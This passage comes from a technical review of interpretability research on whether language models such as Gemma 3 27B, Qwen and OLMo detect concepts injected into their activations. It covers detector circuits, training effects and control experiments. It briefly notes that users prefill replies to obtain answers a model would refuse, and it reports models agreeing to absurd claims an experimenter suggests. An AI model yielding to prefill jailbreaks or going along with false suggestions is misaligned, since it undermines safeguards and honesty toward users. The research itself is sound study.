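to the residual stream. This sum has its highest point at $\alpha=0$, although neither neuron's activation does. Suppose the prompt has already put $4g$ into the stream, because the model is about to answer "no". The gate neuron then reads $4-|\alpha|$, and its activation is $\max(0,\,4-|\alpha|)$.

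| Strength $\alpha$ | $p$ | $n$ | Layer's output along $g$ | Gate activation | Lead of "No" over "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −1 |

The last column shows the lead of "No" over "Yes", which is the gate's activation added to the −1 set by the rest of the model. After a strong injection of either sign, the model favours "Yes", although nothing in the example responds to the injection by pushing it towards "Yes".

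With many such pairs, each reading its own direction $w_i$, the gate neuron reads

$$4-\sum_i |w_i\cdot \alpha v|.$$

This is the pooled detector from the single-layer calculation, with its sign reversed. Many weak responses together can lead to a report even if none would be enough alone, which fits the finding that no small group of evidence carriers is necessary for detection.

A single transcoder feature cannot produce the peak either, because it takes only one reading of its input, as a ReLU neuron does. But Gemma's own neurons are gated, meaning they multiply two readings. If these are $2+\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the injection strength, and the first passes through GELU, the neuron's activation is about 3.9 without an injection and zero at strengths of 2 and −2. A single neuron in the real model could therefore produce a similar peak, so the case for evidence carriers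 depends on the interventions, which showed that the carriers suppress the gate.

### Whether normalisation could produce the peak

Normalisation can also make a gate feature less active whether the injected vector is positive or negative. The transcoders take their input from just after RMSNorm, so the shrinking described earlier affects them too, and equally for both signs. A gate feature that responds to the model's normal state would then be most active without an injection, even if no other feature responded to the injected vector.

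The effect should be small at the strengths that worked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma's activations at layer 37 had an average length of 51,617 at the positions where its answer begins. Their prompts included an image, so the figure is only a rough guide to the text experiments. An injection at strength 4 adds a vector about 36% as long, which shrinks the readings by 6%. But a bias or threshold can magnify such a change, so the effect's size alone doesn't rule it out. For example, if a feature's reading is 10 and its bias is −8, its activation is 2. Shrinking the reading to 9.4 lowers the activation to 1.4, a drop of 30%.

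The intervention on the evidence carriers is better evidence. Returning them to normal roughly doubled the top gate's activity, even though the injected vector remained in the residual stream and its length still caused shrinking. Much of the gate's suppression must therefore come from how MLP features respond to the vector.

Random vectors provide another control. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concept vectors and random vectors, all 20% as long as the existing activation. At that length, normalisation shrinks readings by only 2%. Gemma reported 44.7% of the concept vectors and none of the 150 random ones. Normalisation affects both kinds almost identically, so it cannot account for the difference. But this control measured answers, not gate activity, and random vectors might still lower the gates a little without changing the answer.

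The length of the concept vectors also does not explain which of them Gemma detects. If shrinking were the main cause, longer vectors would be easier to detect, but length correlates slightly negatively with the detection rate (−0.151). The correlation becomes slightly positive (0.161) after controlling for the projection onto $d$. Length may therefore contribute a little, but most of the variation between concepts has another source.

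### How the circuit compares with the 2025 proposal

The Gemma circuit supports Lindsey's idea that a detector could monitor many directions, since different concepts activate different evidence carriers that act on the same gates. But the detector spans many layers and pools weak responses, whereas Lindsey's sketch had separate alarms.

The number of evidence carriers probably overstates the number of monitored directions, because many of the carriers probably overlap and the criteria for choosing them were loose. The 441,000 carriers make up about 7% of all the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61, and almost any feature has some nonzero correlation with detection. Detected and undetected concepts do not correspond neatly to monitored and unmonitored directions, because "monuments" also activates evidence carriers that suppress the gate.

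The circuit does not show the other half of the proposal, that the model compares its activation with the one expected for the particular prompt. As with the trained models, only the researchers had a run without an injection for comparison. Macar and colleagues identified the evidence carriers by how they respond to injection strength after one kind of prompt. In that test, a feature with a fixed threshold and a feature that subtracts $\mu(x)$ would look the same.

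The labels of the evidence carriers suggest that some of them do not subtract the expected amount of a concept. The researchers labelled features by finding the ordinary text that activates them most. The carrier for "granite" has a label about geological terms because it responds to them in ordinary writing, where they are expected. It therefore seems to indicate that geology is present, whether or not the text accounts for it. If Gemma does adjust for the expected amount of geology, it must do so through other features or where the evidence is combined.

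The circuit does depend on context in a simpler way, because the gate features are active when the model is about to answer "no". This corresponds to the $4g$ that the prompt supplied in the example. In an ordinary conversation about rocks, the geology carrier may be very active, but the model isn't about to answer "no", so the circuit has no denial to suppress and the model doesn't report an injected thought. This could prevent most false alarms without the circuit having to estimate how much geology is normal.

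The difference would matter if someone asked about injected thoughts straight after a long passage on granite. A prompt-dependent baseline would account for the geology in the passage, so the gates would stay active. With simple pooling, any geology concepts still active when the model answers would count as evidence of an injection. The picture experiments were similar, and Gemma almost never mistook a visible object for an injected thought under the main prompt. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not record the evidence carriers or the gates, so Gemma may have answered correctly because the pictures hardly activated the carriers at the answer position, rather than because it subtracted a baseline that depended on the pictures.

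## How training could produce such a detector

Training never involves injections, so a detector in Opus 4.1 or Gemma 3 27B must either help with normal text or be a side effect of something that does. Lindsey suggested a use for the related ability to notice words that the model did not choose to write.

### Checking words against earlier predictions

Users can write the beginning of a Claude model's reply, which is called prefilling. Some do this to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, and Anthropic trains its models to resist it. To recognise a prefill, the model has to estimate how likely it was to write those words. It could recompute that likelihood from the text or use the predictions it made before the words appeared.

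Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words, described earlier, supports the second method. Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept a prefilled word as its own if he had injected that word's concept beforehand. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect. The model sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The text was the same in every condition, so the model's judgement must have drawn on its earlier activations.

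Training could reward this kind of check. Lindsey points out that knowing whether recent words were likely helps a model predict the next ones, because it indicates how predictable the text is. After post-training, the same check could help a model notice prefills.

The attention heads he proposes for the comparison come from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Concordance heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when the colour was red. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal in their input with "red" changed the answer from yes to no, and scaling a single head's output could be enough to flip it. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Haiku did not seem to work out the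 right answer first and then compare it with the one given.

These heads show that training can produce a fairly general check for mismatches. But they compared parts of a statement in the prompt, and Lindsey suggests only that they might also compare a word with the model's own prediction. Detecting injections probably relies on something else as well, since that ability and the comparison with predictions peak at different layers in Opus 4.1. Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out a simple explanation for the detection of noise, that models pick out a disturbed sentence merely because its words have become less probable.

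### A default answer that evidence can switch off

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that resembles the one in Gemma, and there is a clear reason training would produce it. When used as a plain text predictor, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about such a person, but pre-training rewards a plausible guess. Fine-tuning then trains the assistant to say that it lacks the information.

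Anthropic researchers found that Haiku does this with "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. This suppression allows Haiku to answer "Basketball" for Michael Jordan, while the "can't answer" features stay active for Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The circuit can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar.

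In Gemma, likewise, gate features promote "No" by default until evidence carriers suppress them. An injected concept might act as a sign that the model knows the answer. The prompt is a question about the content of the injected thought, and a strongly active "bread" concept gives the model an answer. This would explain why concept vectors lead to more reports than random ones, even if the model makes no comparison to a baseline. It fits less well with Opus 4.1's reports of negated vectors, or with the pictures that Gemma named correctly without calling them injected thoughts.

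The resemblance is only in form, and it is between two different models. Gemma's gate features respond to the word "no" in many kinds of text, with no special connection to missing knowledge. Measuring these features while Gemma answers questions about familiar and unfamiliar people would show whether the two abilities share any parts.

### How trained networks respond to disturbances

A detector could also be a by-product of how networks handle errors in their own activations. Superposition causes interference, so a network benefits from layers that reduce small deviations before they add up.

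Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ for two prompts after a model's first layer. They then ran the first prompt with $A$ replaced by

$$A + t\,(B-A)$$

and increased $t$ from 0 to 1. For prompts with different likely continuations, the output hardly changed at first, changed abruptly around the middle and then levelled off again. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. Models with random weights showed nearly straight lines instead, and the change became more abrupt with training and with model size. So ordinary training teaches networks to ignore small deviations and respond sharply to some larger ones.

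Canceling a deviation might leave a usable signal, because a layer has to write roughly the deviation's negative into the residual stream, and later layers could use that correction to detect the anomaly. But a network can also be unaffected by a deviation because the deviation doesn't push any neuron past its threshold, and then there is no correction to detect.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) later found that the damping depends on direction. Models were more sensitive to some directions than to others when activations were rotated without changing their length. This could make some concepts easier to detect than others at the same injection strength. It could also explain why random vectors rarely lead to a report, if the layers after the injection remove most of their effect.

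*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that a model's later layers tend to push natural activations apart into separate regions, while synthetic activations, which no text produced, mostly share a region. A score based on the barrier between two activations separated natural from synthetic pairs almost perfectly (0.938 to 0.996 across models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers calculated this score by running the model on many altered activations, but a model answering a question has only one activation at each position. The result shows that the layers process the two kinds differently, but not that the model can detect the difference.

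Networks can also compensate for missing signals, which researchers call self-repair. In one experiment on Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of the attention heads to change the model's answer. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough, so they suspect that later heads had taken over when earlier ones stopped attending. This is another reason why removing Gemma's attention layers one at a time may understate their role.

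None of these studies asked models about injections, so the link to detection is a conjecture. Janiak and colleagues also mention that Gemma was a notable exception to the pattern they saw in other model families. Stable regions are therefore a doubtful explanation for detection in Gemma, the one model whose detection circuit researchers have traced in detail.

### When the ability appears during training

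*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares models at different stages of training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials where nothing was injected, and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials where a concept was injected at strengths up to 4. Its answers therefore did not indicate whether a concept had been injected at these strengths.

For a finer comparison, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a version from each stage. After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a frozen earlier copy, DPO minimises

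$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})}-\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Imitation, by contrast, never singles out a reply to avoid.

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-positive rate. After DPO, it was 9.8 points above, with almost no false positives. Macar and colleagues trained the supervised version further in several ways to find out what made the difference, using the same 5,000 pairs each time.

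| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected replies | −16.2 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

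Contrasting better replies with worse ones clearly matters. But training on random preferences, which teach nothing about quality, moved the score from −11.5 to about zero, nearly half of the improvement from standard DPO. The result also depended on $\beta$, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 eliminated the gain over false positives.

The subject of the training pairs mattered much less. When Macar and colleagues removed each of eight kinds of data in turn, such as code, mathematics and science, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on one kind alone gave scores from +3.8 for safety data, which was not clearly above zero, to +14.9 for multilingual data. So OLMo did not need training pairs about its own thoughts, or about refusing requests, to begin distinguishing injections.

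DPO may not fully explain Gemma's score. Applying DPO to the base model raised the score to only +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for the version Google released.

### Weakening refusal and adding a trained vector

Post-training also teaches many models to deny having thoughts, and this could suppress correct reports. Macar and colleagues tested this by weakening the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Detection also improved in four other models, by varying amounts. Removing a random direction did not have this effect.

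A less strict threshold could account for the whole change. Suppose the model's evidence for an injection is normally distributed, with the same spread in trials with and without one. The rates of 63.8% and 7.3% then imply that an injection raises the evidence by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Raising the threshold until only 10.8% of injections pass it would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The ordinary model may therefore have the same evidence but a stricter threshold for saying yes. After the change, the gate features were still most active without an injection, so the circuit does not seem to depend on refusal.

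In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned five models to prefer replies that affirm some counterpart to human inner states over replies that deny it. This raised detection at strength 2 in all five and kept false positives near zero. Training for emotional language mostly produced false reports, and training for tentative language had no effect, so whether a model denies having inner states seems to matter more than its tone.

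Macar and colleagues got a larger effect from a still smaller change. They trained a single bias vector, which they added to the output of one MLP layer in Gemma for every prompt. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. It worked best at layer 29, where it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct reports that also named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

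The bias vector is the same with and without an injection, so the information that distinguishes the two cases has to come from how Gemma's original weights respond to the injected concept. This is strong evidence that the released model could already detect injections far better than its answers suggest. But the bias vector also suppressed the top gate feature and moved much of the detection to features in the last few layers, so the improved reports may rely on a somewhat different mechanism from the ordinary ones.

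Gemma got worse, however, at recognising prefills. With the bias vector, it identified 16.1% of prefilled replies, down from 36.3%, and wrongly disowned 3.1% of its own, down from 5.6%. Greater reluctance to disown text explains only part of the drop in identified prefills, because under the same assumptions as before, the separation between the two kinds of reply also fell, from 1.24 to 0.88 standard deviations. If one mechanism were responsible for both abilities, they should have improved together. The bias vector also made Gemma's replies shorter and more assertive, which complicates the comparison.

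### A new detector or a new default

Preference training might build the detector, or it might mainly teach the model to answer "No" reliably when nothing has been injected, so that a signal that existed before this training can affect its answers visibly. A base model that reports an injection 42% of the time when there is none has no consistent "No" for an injection to change.

Macar and colleagues favour the first explanation, at least for the gates. In the base model, the top gate feature's peak at zero strength is much weaker, and another gate has no such peak. However, they analysed both versions with transcoders trained on the post-trained model, and these transcoders may describe the base model less well. They also found no layer in the base model whose removal affected detection, but this is weak evidence because the base model reports injections equally often whether or not one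 has occurred.

Lowering a threshold would not normally reverse the sign of a result, but it can when injected concepts differ in their effects. OLMo's change from −11.5 to +9.8 therefore suggests, but does not establish, that DPO built something new. In this invented example, an injection raises the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by 4 for a quarter of concepts and lowers it by 2 for the rest. Only the starting gap changes between the rows.

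| Starting gap | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" for a quarter of concepts | "Yes" for the rest | Average with injection | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 12% | 33% | −17 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 50% | 0.2% | 13% | +11 |

The model responds to each injection exactly the same way in both rows. With a firmer "No", the probability of "yes" is already close to zero, so only upward shifts are visible. Garbled replies could add to the negative scores. The judge counts them as failures to detect, which lowers the detection rate most in a model that often says yes.

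The example also shows that a model can get a positive score without having a detector, because injections that merely randomized its answers would also produce a positive score. The control questions and random vectors make this explanation unlikely for the released Gemma. Running the same controls on OLMo's intermediate versions would show whether it is also unlikely for them.

Other evidence suggests that part of the ability develops before preference training. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo models learn to detect and locate noise in their activations during pre-training, and Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B could locate strong injections by the end of pre-training. Most likely, pre-training produces many responses to disturbed activations, and preference training adds a reliable "No" answer and strengthens the connections that let those responses suppress it. How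 much it strengthens them is unclear, and Macar and colleagues say that they did not identify the mechanism behind the change.

Measuring the logit gap for each concept before and after DPO would help show what the training changed. If the model detects the same concepts after DPO that already moved the supervised model towards "yes", the training mostly changed the model's default answer. If different concepts move it towards "yes" afterwards, the training also changed how the model responds to an injection.

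## Whether models detect an injection or any irregularity

If pre-training leaves a model with many responses to disturbed activations, things other than injections may also trigger them. Lindsey's main experiment cannot show whether they do, because each trial either injects a concept that the text does not account for or leaves the activations undisturbed. A model that reports an injection whenever it detects any irregularity would do as well as one that specifically detects injections.

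### Noticing without naming

The test that replaced the model's "Ok." with a word such as "Bread." was part of a larger study by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), reported in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, another version of the paper introduced earlier. They injected 821 concepts, made up of Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns, into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs. With injections, detection rates reached 53.9%, but the models named the concept correctly much less often. The rates count only coherent replies, and a strength was included only if at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer. Some of the rates may therefore be based on a small and unrepresentative share of the replies.

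When Qwen named an unrelated concept, the word was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 74.8%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Gemma's false reports after "Trial 30" were about apples too, as were many from the helpful-only version of Opus 4. "Apple" could be Qwen's default reply when asked for a word, since the model gives it a probability of 97% when told "Name a word." But Llama gives it only 0.01% after the same instruction, so this doesn't explain Llama's guesses.

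Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They argue that if the models had partial access to the concept, wrong guesses would tend to resemble it. Their scoring undermines this argument. They told the judge to be very lenient and to accept "anything in the same semantic neighborhood", such as "food" for "hamburger", so near misses counted as correct and only unrelated words could count as wrong.

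Stopping the injection early gives better evidence. In the main experiment, the vector stayed in place while the model wrote its reply. When Lederman and Mahowald injected it only during the prompt, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept far less often, especially after injections in the middle and late layers. Detection therefore depends on what has happened by the end of the prompt, while naming the concept depends heavily on the vector continuing to push the reply towards the concept word.

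The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. After injections at layers 20 to 35, Qwen gave "apple" and other wrong guesses about 12 words into its reply. It gave correct names after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Qwen also named concepts inconsistently, giving the right name every time in only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength.

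Putting the concept word in the model's earlier reply helped the model name the concept more than it helped it notice the injection. At the best layer, correct identification rose from 10.5% to 30.9% in Qwen and from 4.5% to 17.1% in Llama, while detection rose by at most 11 and 8 percentage points, respectively. This is unsurprising, because a model whose last reply was "Bread" has an obvious word to name when it reports an injected thought.

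The results support separating detection from naming, but calling detection "content-agnostic" goes too far. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model choose from a numbered list, its answers carried information about the concept, even though a model asked to name it freely may say "apple".

A detector can respond selectively to disturbances even when the model names the injected concepts poorly. The single-layer detector described earlier responds only to particular directions, but it writes the same anomaly vector whichever one is active, so its output doesn't identify the direction. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested with images, behaved similarly. It reported 61.3% of concept vectors but only 9.3% of random vectors of the same relative length, and it named the concept exactly in 3.3% of trials.

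### When ordinary text looks unusual

In a rival explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald call probability matching, injecting "bread" makes a model predict text about bread. The prompt, which never mentions bread, then becomes improbable, as does the model's own "Ok." The model could use this mismatch as evidence that someone has interfered with it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to working out that you are drunk because the world is spinning. Lindsey's proposed detector instead predicts the activations from the context and finds that the actual activations depart from that prediction.

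A model that relied on such surprise should also find the text suspicious when it comes from another model's conversation. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald showed each model a transcript in which a researcher explains the experiment to a fictional model, which replies "Ok." The transcript ends with the question about injected thoughts, still unanswered. While injecting a concept into the model reading the transcript, they asked it whether the fictional model had received an injection.

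Both readers often reported an injection in the other model when they had received one themselves, and never did otherwise, although the transcript contained no evidence either way. When the concept was injected into Qwen's late layers at the highest strengths, Qwen reported injections in the other model more often than it reported them in itself under the original prompt.

At earlier layers, reports about the model itself were much more common, by up to 51 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence of direct access, meaning the models detect something about their own states without inferring it from the text. They later lost confidence in that reading because the two prompts also differed in length and layout. The original was a short conversation, while the other put a whole transcript into a single message.

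To test whether this mattered, they kept the long format but told Qwen that the transcript showed a conversation with Qwen itself. Reports after early injections were then about as rare as they had been for the other model, even when the final question asked Qwen to answer from its "current internals". Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the format.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short prompt in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into a second model called "Chat". Reports about Chat were far more common than with the long transcript, but often still less common than reports about Qwen itself. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access. But the prompt gave Chat a conversational role that Qwen's format does not normally include, and Lederman and Mahowald are now less sure of their original conclusion.

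False reports about another model do not establish probability matching either. If the model reading the transcript has an anomaly detector of the kind Lindsey proposed, the injection could activate it. The resulting anomaly vector indicates that something departed from its baseline, but it doesn't necessarily indicate whose activations changed. The model could therefore answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts regardless of which model the question is about. Its reports would then be false even though the detector had responded to a real injection.

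The experiment with the concept word distinguishes the two explanations better. Under probability matching, replacing "Ok." with "Bread." should make the text fit the expectations altered by the injection and so reduce reports. This happened when Qwen judged the other model. Without an injection, Qwen took the stray word as a sign of interference in 58% of trials. With the same concept injected into Qwen, the rate fell to as low as 34%, as if the word now looked normal. But when Qwen was asked about itself, the word made it more likely to report the injection. Altered expectations thus seem to affect how Qwen judges text, but they cannot explain this increase, because they would have lowered the detection rate. Llama did not show the same fall when judging the other model.

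### Agreeing to absurd claims

An injection might also make a model more willing to accept whatever an experimenter suggests. Lederman and Mahowald still told the model that half of the trials would involve an intervention, but changed what the intervention was supposed to do. Depending on the version, it would let the model see images, feel that it had hands, touch things or see the user's face. Injections made the model more likely to falsely claim such experiences, and increased plausible claims more than implausible ones.

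In the most extreme version, Qwen was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It always said no when no concept was injected. It said yes in up to 12% to 16% of trials with an injection, most often when the concept was injected at layer 30.

The usual control questions had not revealed this tendency. In a test with 20 such questions, Qwen's answers shifted substantially on only one that it normally answered "no", whether it had a special interest in fruits (22.7% yes). For Llama, the exception was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%). Injections in the intermediate layers mostly favoured "no" on these questions. The description of an experiment therefore seems to affect the answers, and models may report some injected thoughts because they are inclined to agree that the announced intervention has taken place.

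Lederman and Mahowald regard most of the reports as genuine detection because Qwen accepted the claim about the cow much less often than it reported injected thoughts. This is reasonable, but we can't work out from the rates what share of the reports to discount. As with the earlier control questions, the same shift in the logits has less effect on an answer that starts out nearly certain, and "no" is presumably closer to certain for the question about the cow than for the one about injected thoughts.

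### Pushing a concept through the prompt

In Lindsey's design, an intervention on the activations and an unusual internal state always occur together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition that should make the model's state unusual without intervening on its activations. Before the explanation of the experiment, they inserted a passage telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, could not stop thinking about it and had to mention it in every reply. They called this the "gaslight" condition and tested it with 32 concepts, including rivers, sushi and justice.

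In the first version of the test, a model could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished injections from ordinary trials much as Lindsey's models had, but they also reported injections in trials with the obsessive passage. The table gives the share of trials in which three other models reported an injected thought.

| Model | Nothing unusual | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
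|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt pushed the concept as when the researchers injected it. This contrast is less striking because the injections were at layer 8, and other studies of this model got much higher detection rates at layer 37, which Singh and colleagues did not try.

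The two permitted answers also don't cover a thought that came from the prompt. If a passage has just described being unable to stop thinking about rivers, "a thought was injected" may be a better description than "nothing happened", even if the model can identify the passage as the source. In a second version, Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

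| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Concept injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Concept pushed by the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When a concept had been injected, Llama was nearly as likely to attribute the irregularity to the prompt as to an injected thought. With another wording, it answered "injected thought" so often that its answers did not distinguish the conditions, while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. No model that passed the first version of the test reliably passed the second. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity and do not show that models track interventions on their activations.

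The table supports only part of that conclusion. Llama reported either kind of interference in 78% of trials with an injection, 45% with the obsessive passage and 34% with neither. It was much more sensitive to the injection than to the passage, although it couldn't identify which kind of interference had occurred. The injection may just have disturbed the activations more, since nobody matched the two conditions for their effect inside the model.

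Llama also failed a part of the task that requires no access to its activations. The obsessive passage was in the prompt, and "manipulated prompt" described it exactly, yet Llama chose that answer only 27.7% of the time. Llama may therefore be bad at following the instructions, whatever its detector responds to.

The false reports are evidence against a detector that accurately adjusts its baseline to the prompt, but a cruder anomaly detector could easily respond in both conditions. If its baseline is the usual activation when someone asks about an experiment, a strong "rivers" component would be anomalous whether it came from an added vector or from a strange passage a few lines earlier.

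### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect answers would not establish introspection in their sense, which requires second-order representations. A first-order representation is about the task or the world. For example, activity along the "bread" direction represents bread. A second-order representation is about another representation, and could represent the bread activity as stronger than it should be.

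Every layer of a transformer reads activations, so reading an activation is not enough to make a computation second-order. A model that judges a review's sentiment relies on its internal representation of that sentiment, and nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the difference to that between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

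They give an example of a detector that would answer accurately without introspection. Suppose that injections make activations longer, and that a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's norm, or length, exceeds a threshold. The sentence would usually be true, and the injection would have caused it by an internal route. But the rule does not represent the activation as an activation. It resembles the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature and whose behavior can be explained without saying that it represents anything.

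No accepted test separates such a rule from a second-order representation, but Singh and colleagues suggest what would count as better evidence:

- The signal should generalise to the other kinds of abnormal processing that it supposedly represents.
- Later computations should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express less confidence.
- It should follow the intervention and not a cue that usually accompanies it. For the norm rule, one would test long activations without an intervention, and interventions that leave the length unchanged.

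Experiments with random vectors of matched length give evidence against the idea that several models detect injections by norm alone. But the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not use the signal to resist it. The features traced in Gemma 3 27B also seem first-order, since they respond to geological terms or come before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text. No known role of these features requires describing them as representations of Gemma's own state.

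Zou and colleagues treat anomaly detection and introspection as compatible. They adopt Lindsey's four criteria, under which a report of an internal change can be introspective if the change causes the report through an internal route and the model does not translate the change directly into an answer. Anomaly detection could be the first stage of such a process. Even the simple single-layer detector might meet these criteria, because it turns many different injected vectors into a common signal that something is out of place, which later layers can use to answer a question.

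The norm rule is harder to judge by Lindsey's criteria. It satisfies the first three, and whether it satisfies the fourth depends on whether a signal that the length exceeds a threshold counts as a representation of the model's state. Ferrara has a weaker requirement, which he calls second-order access. One part of the computation must read or use another part's state, so that the report describes the change and isn't just an effect of it. A learned association can be enough to meet this requirement.

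These positions disagree more about what introspection means than about the mechanism, so tracing the whole circuit could still leave the disagreement unresolved. Experiments can, however, test how general the detector is. Zou and colleagues used a localisation task in which random directions did not raise reports above the false-positive level, and they take this as evidence against a detector that responds to any large deviation.

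### Interventions without a concept

If models reported any irregularity in their activations, they would report even those that have no meaning. Ferrara tested this in August 2026 with *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* by taking a question from an ordinary benchmark, altering one part of the model's computation, and asking the model whether anything changed. The alteration can scale an activation, add noise to it or replace it. None of these changes corresponds to a concept that the model could name.

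The method includes three comparisons. The first is a sham run, in which the model gets the same questions with nothing altered. The second uses a random change, ideally adjusted to disturb the output as much as the main intervention does. This is stricter than matching vector lengths, since vectors of the same length can have very different effects. In the third, an unaltered copy of the model tries to answer from the visible text alone, which tests whether the evidence was already in the text.

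The two models that Ferrara tested most did no better than guessing at telling altered runs from sham runs. Guessing would give an altered run the higher detection score half the time, counting each tie as half a win. An equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter, put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. In a smaller test of eight models from seven families, none did reliably better than chance.

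This is evidence against a detector that makes untrained models report every disturbance. But the models were small, with 15 billion parameters or fewer, and they had to reply in a fixed format, which suppressed detection in Gemma in another experiment. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, so a weak signal could appear only in its stated confidence, and one did appear there.

Models do report some other disturbances that contain no concept. Fornasiere and colleagues found that most of the models they tested reported random noise added at every layer. Whether a model reports a disturbance depends on the kind of disturbance and on how the question is asked, so neither the claim that models detect only injected concepts nor the claim that they detect any irregularity fits all of the results.

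Ferrara also proposes a way to estimate how many correct reports come from what he calls leakage. A disturbance may push the model directly towards words such as "something felt unusual" without any part of the model having registered the disturbance. Let $D$ measure how much an intervention changes the model's predictions for the next token. The detection margin, meaning the rate of "yes" with an intervention minus the rate in sham runs, is then extrapolated to interventions with almost no effect on the output:

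$$m_0=\lim_{D\to 0^+}\left[\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{intervention},D)-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{sham})\right],\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{m_0}{\bar m}.$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average margin over all interventions, and $\lambda$ is the estimated share of that margin due to leakage. If the average margin were 40 percentage points and 10 remained as $D$ approached zero, $\lambda$ would be 75%.

A substantial $m_0$ would be good evidence of detection, because a visibly disturbed output could not explain it. A small one would be harder to interpret, because the proposed anomaly detector has a threshold and might respond only to injections strong enough to change the output as well. Its margin would then vanish as $D$ approached zero, and the formula would count all its correct reports as leakage. Ferrara's models had no meaningful margin to divide, so his experiment did not test the method on a model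 that detects injections.

### Injected concepts that models report as seen

Images can also activate concepts, so a model that processes images has to distinguish what it sees from what researchers inject. In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six such models. Only Gemma 3 27B clearly named injected concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. With the same injection, it gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials with the first question and 3.3% with the second.

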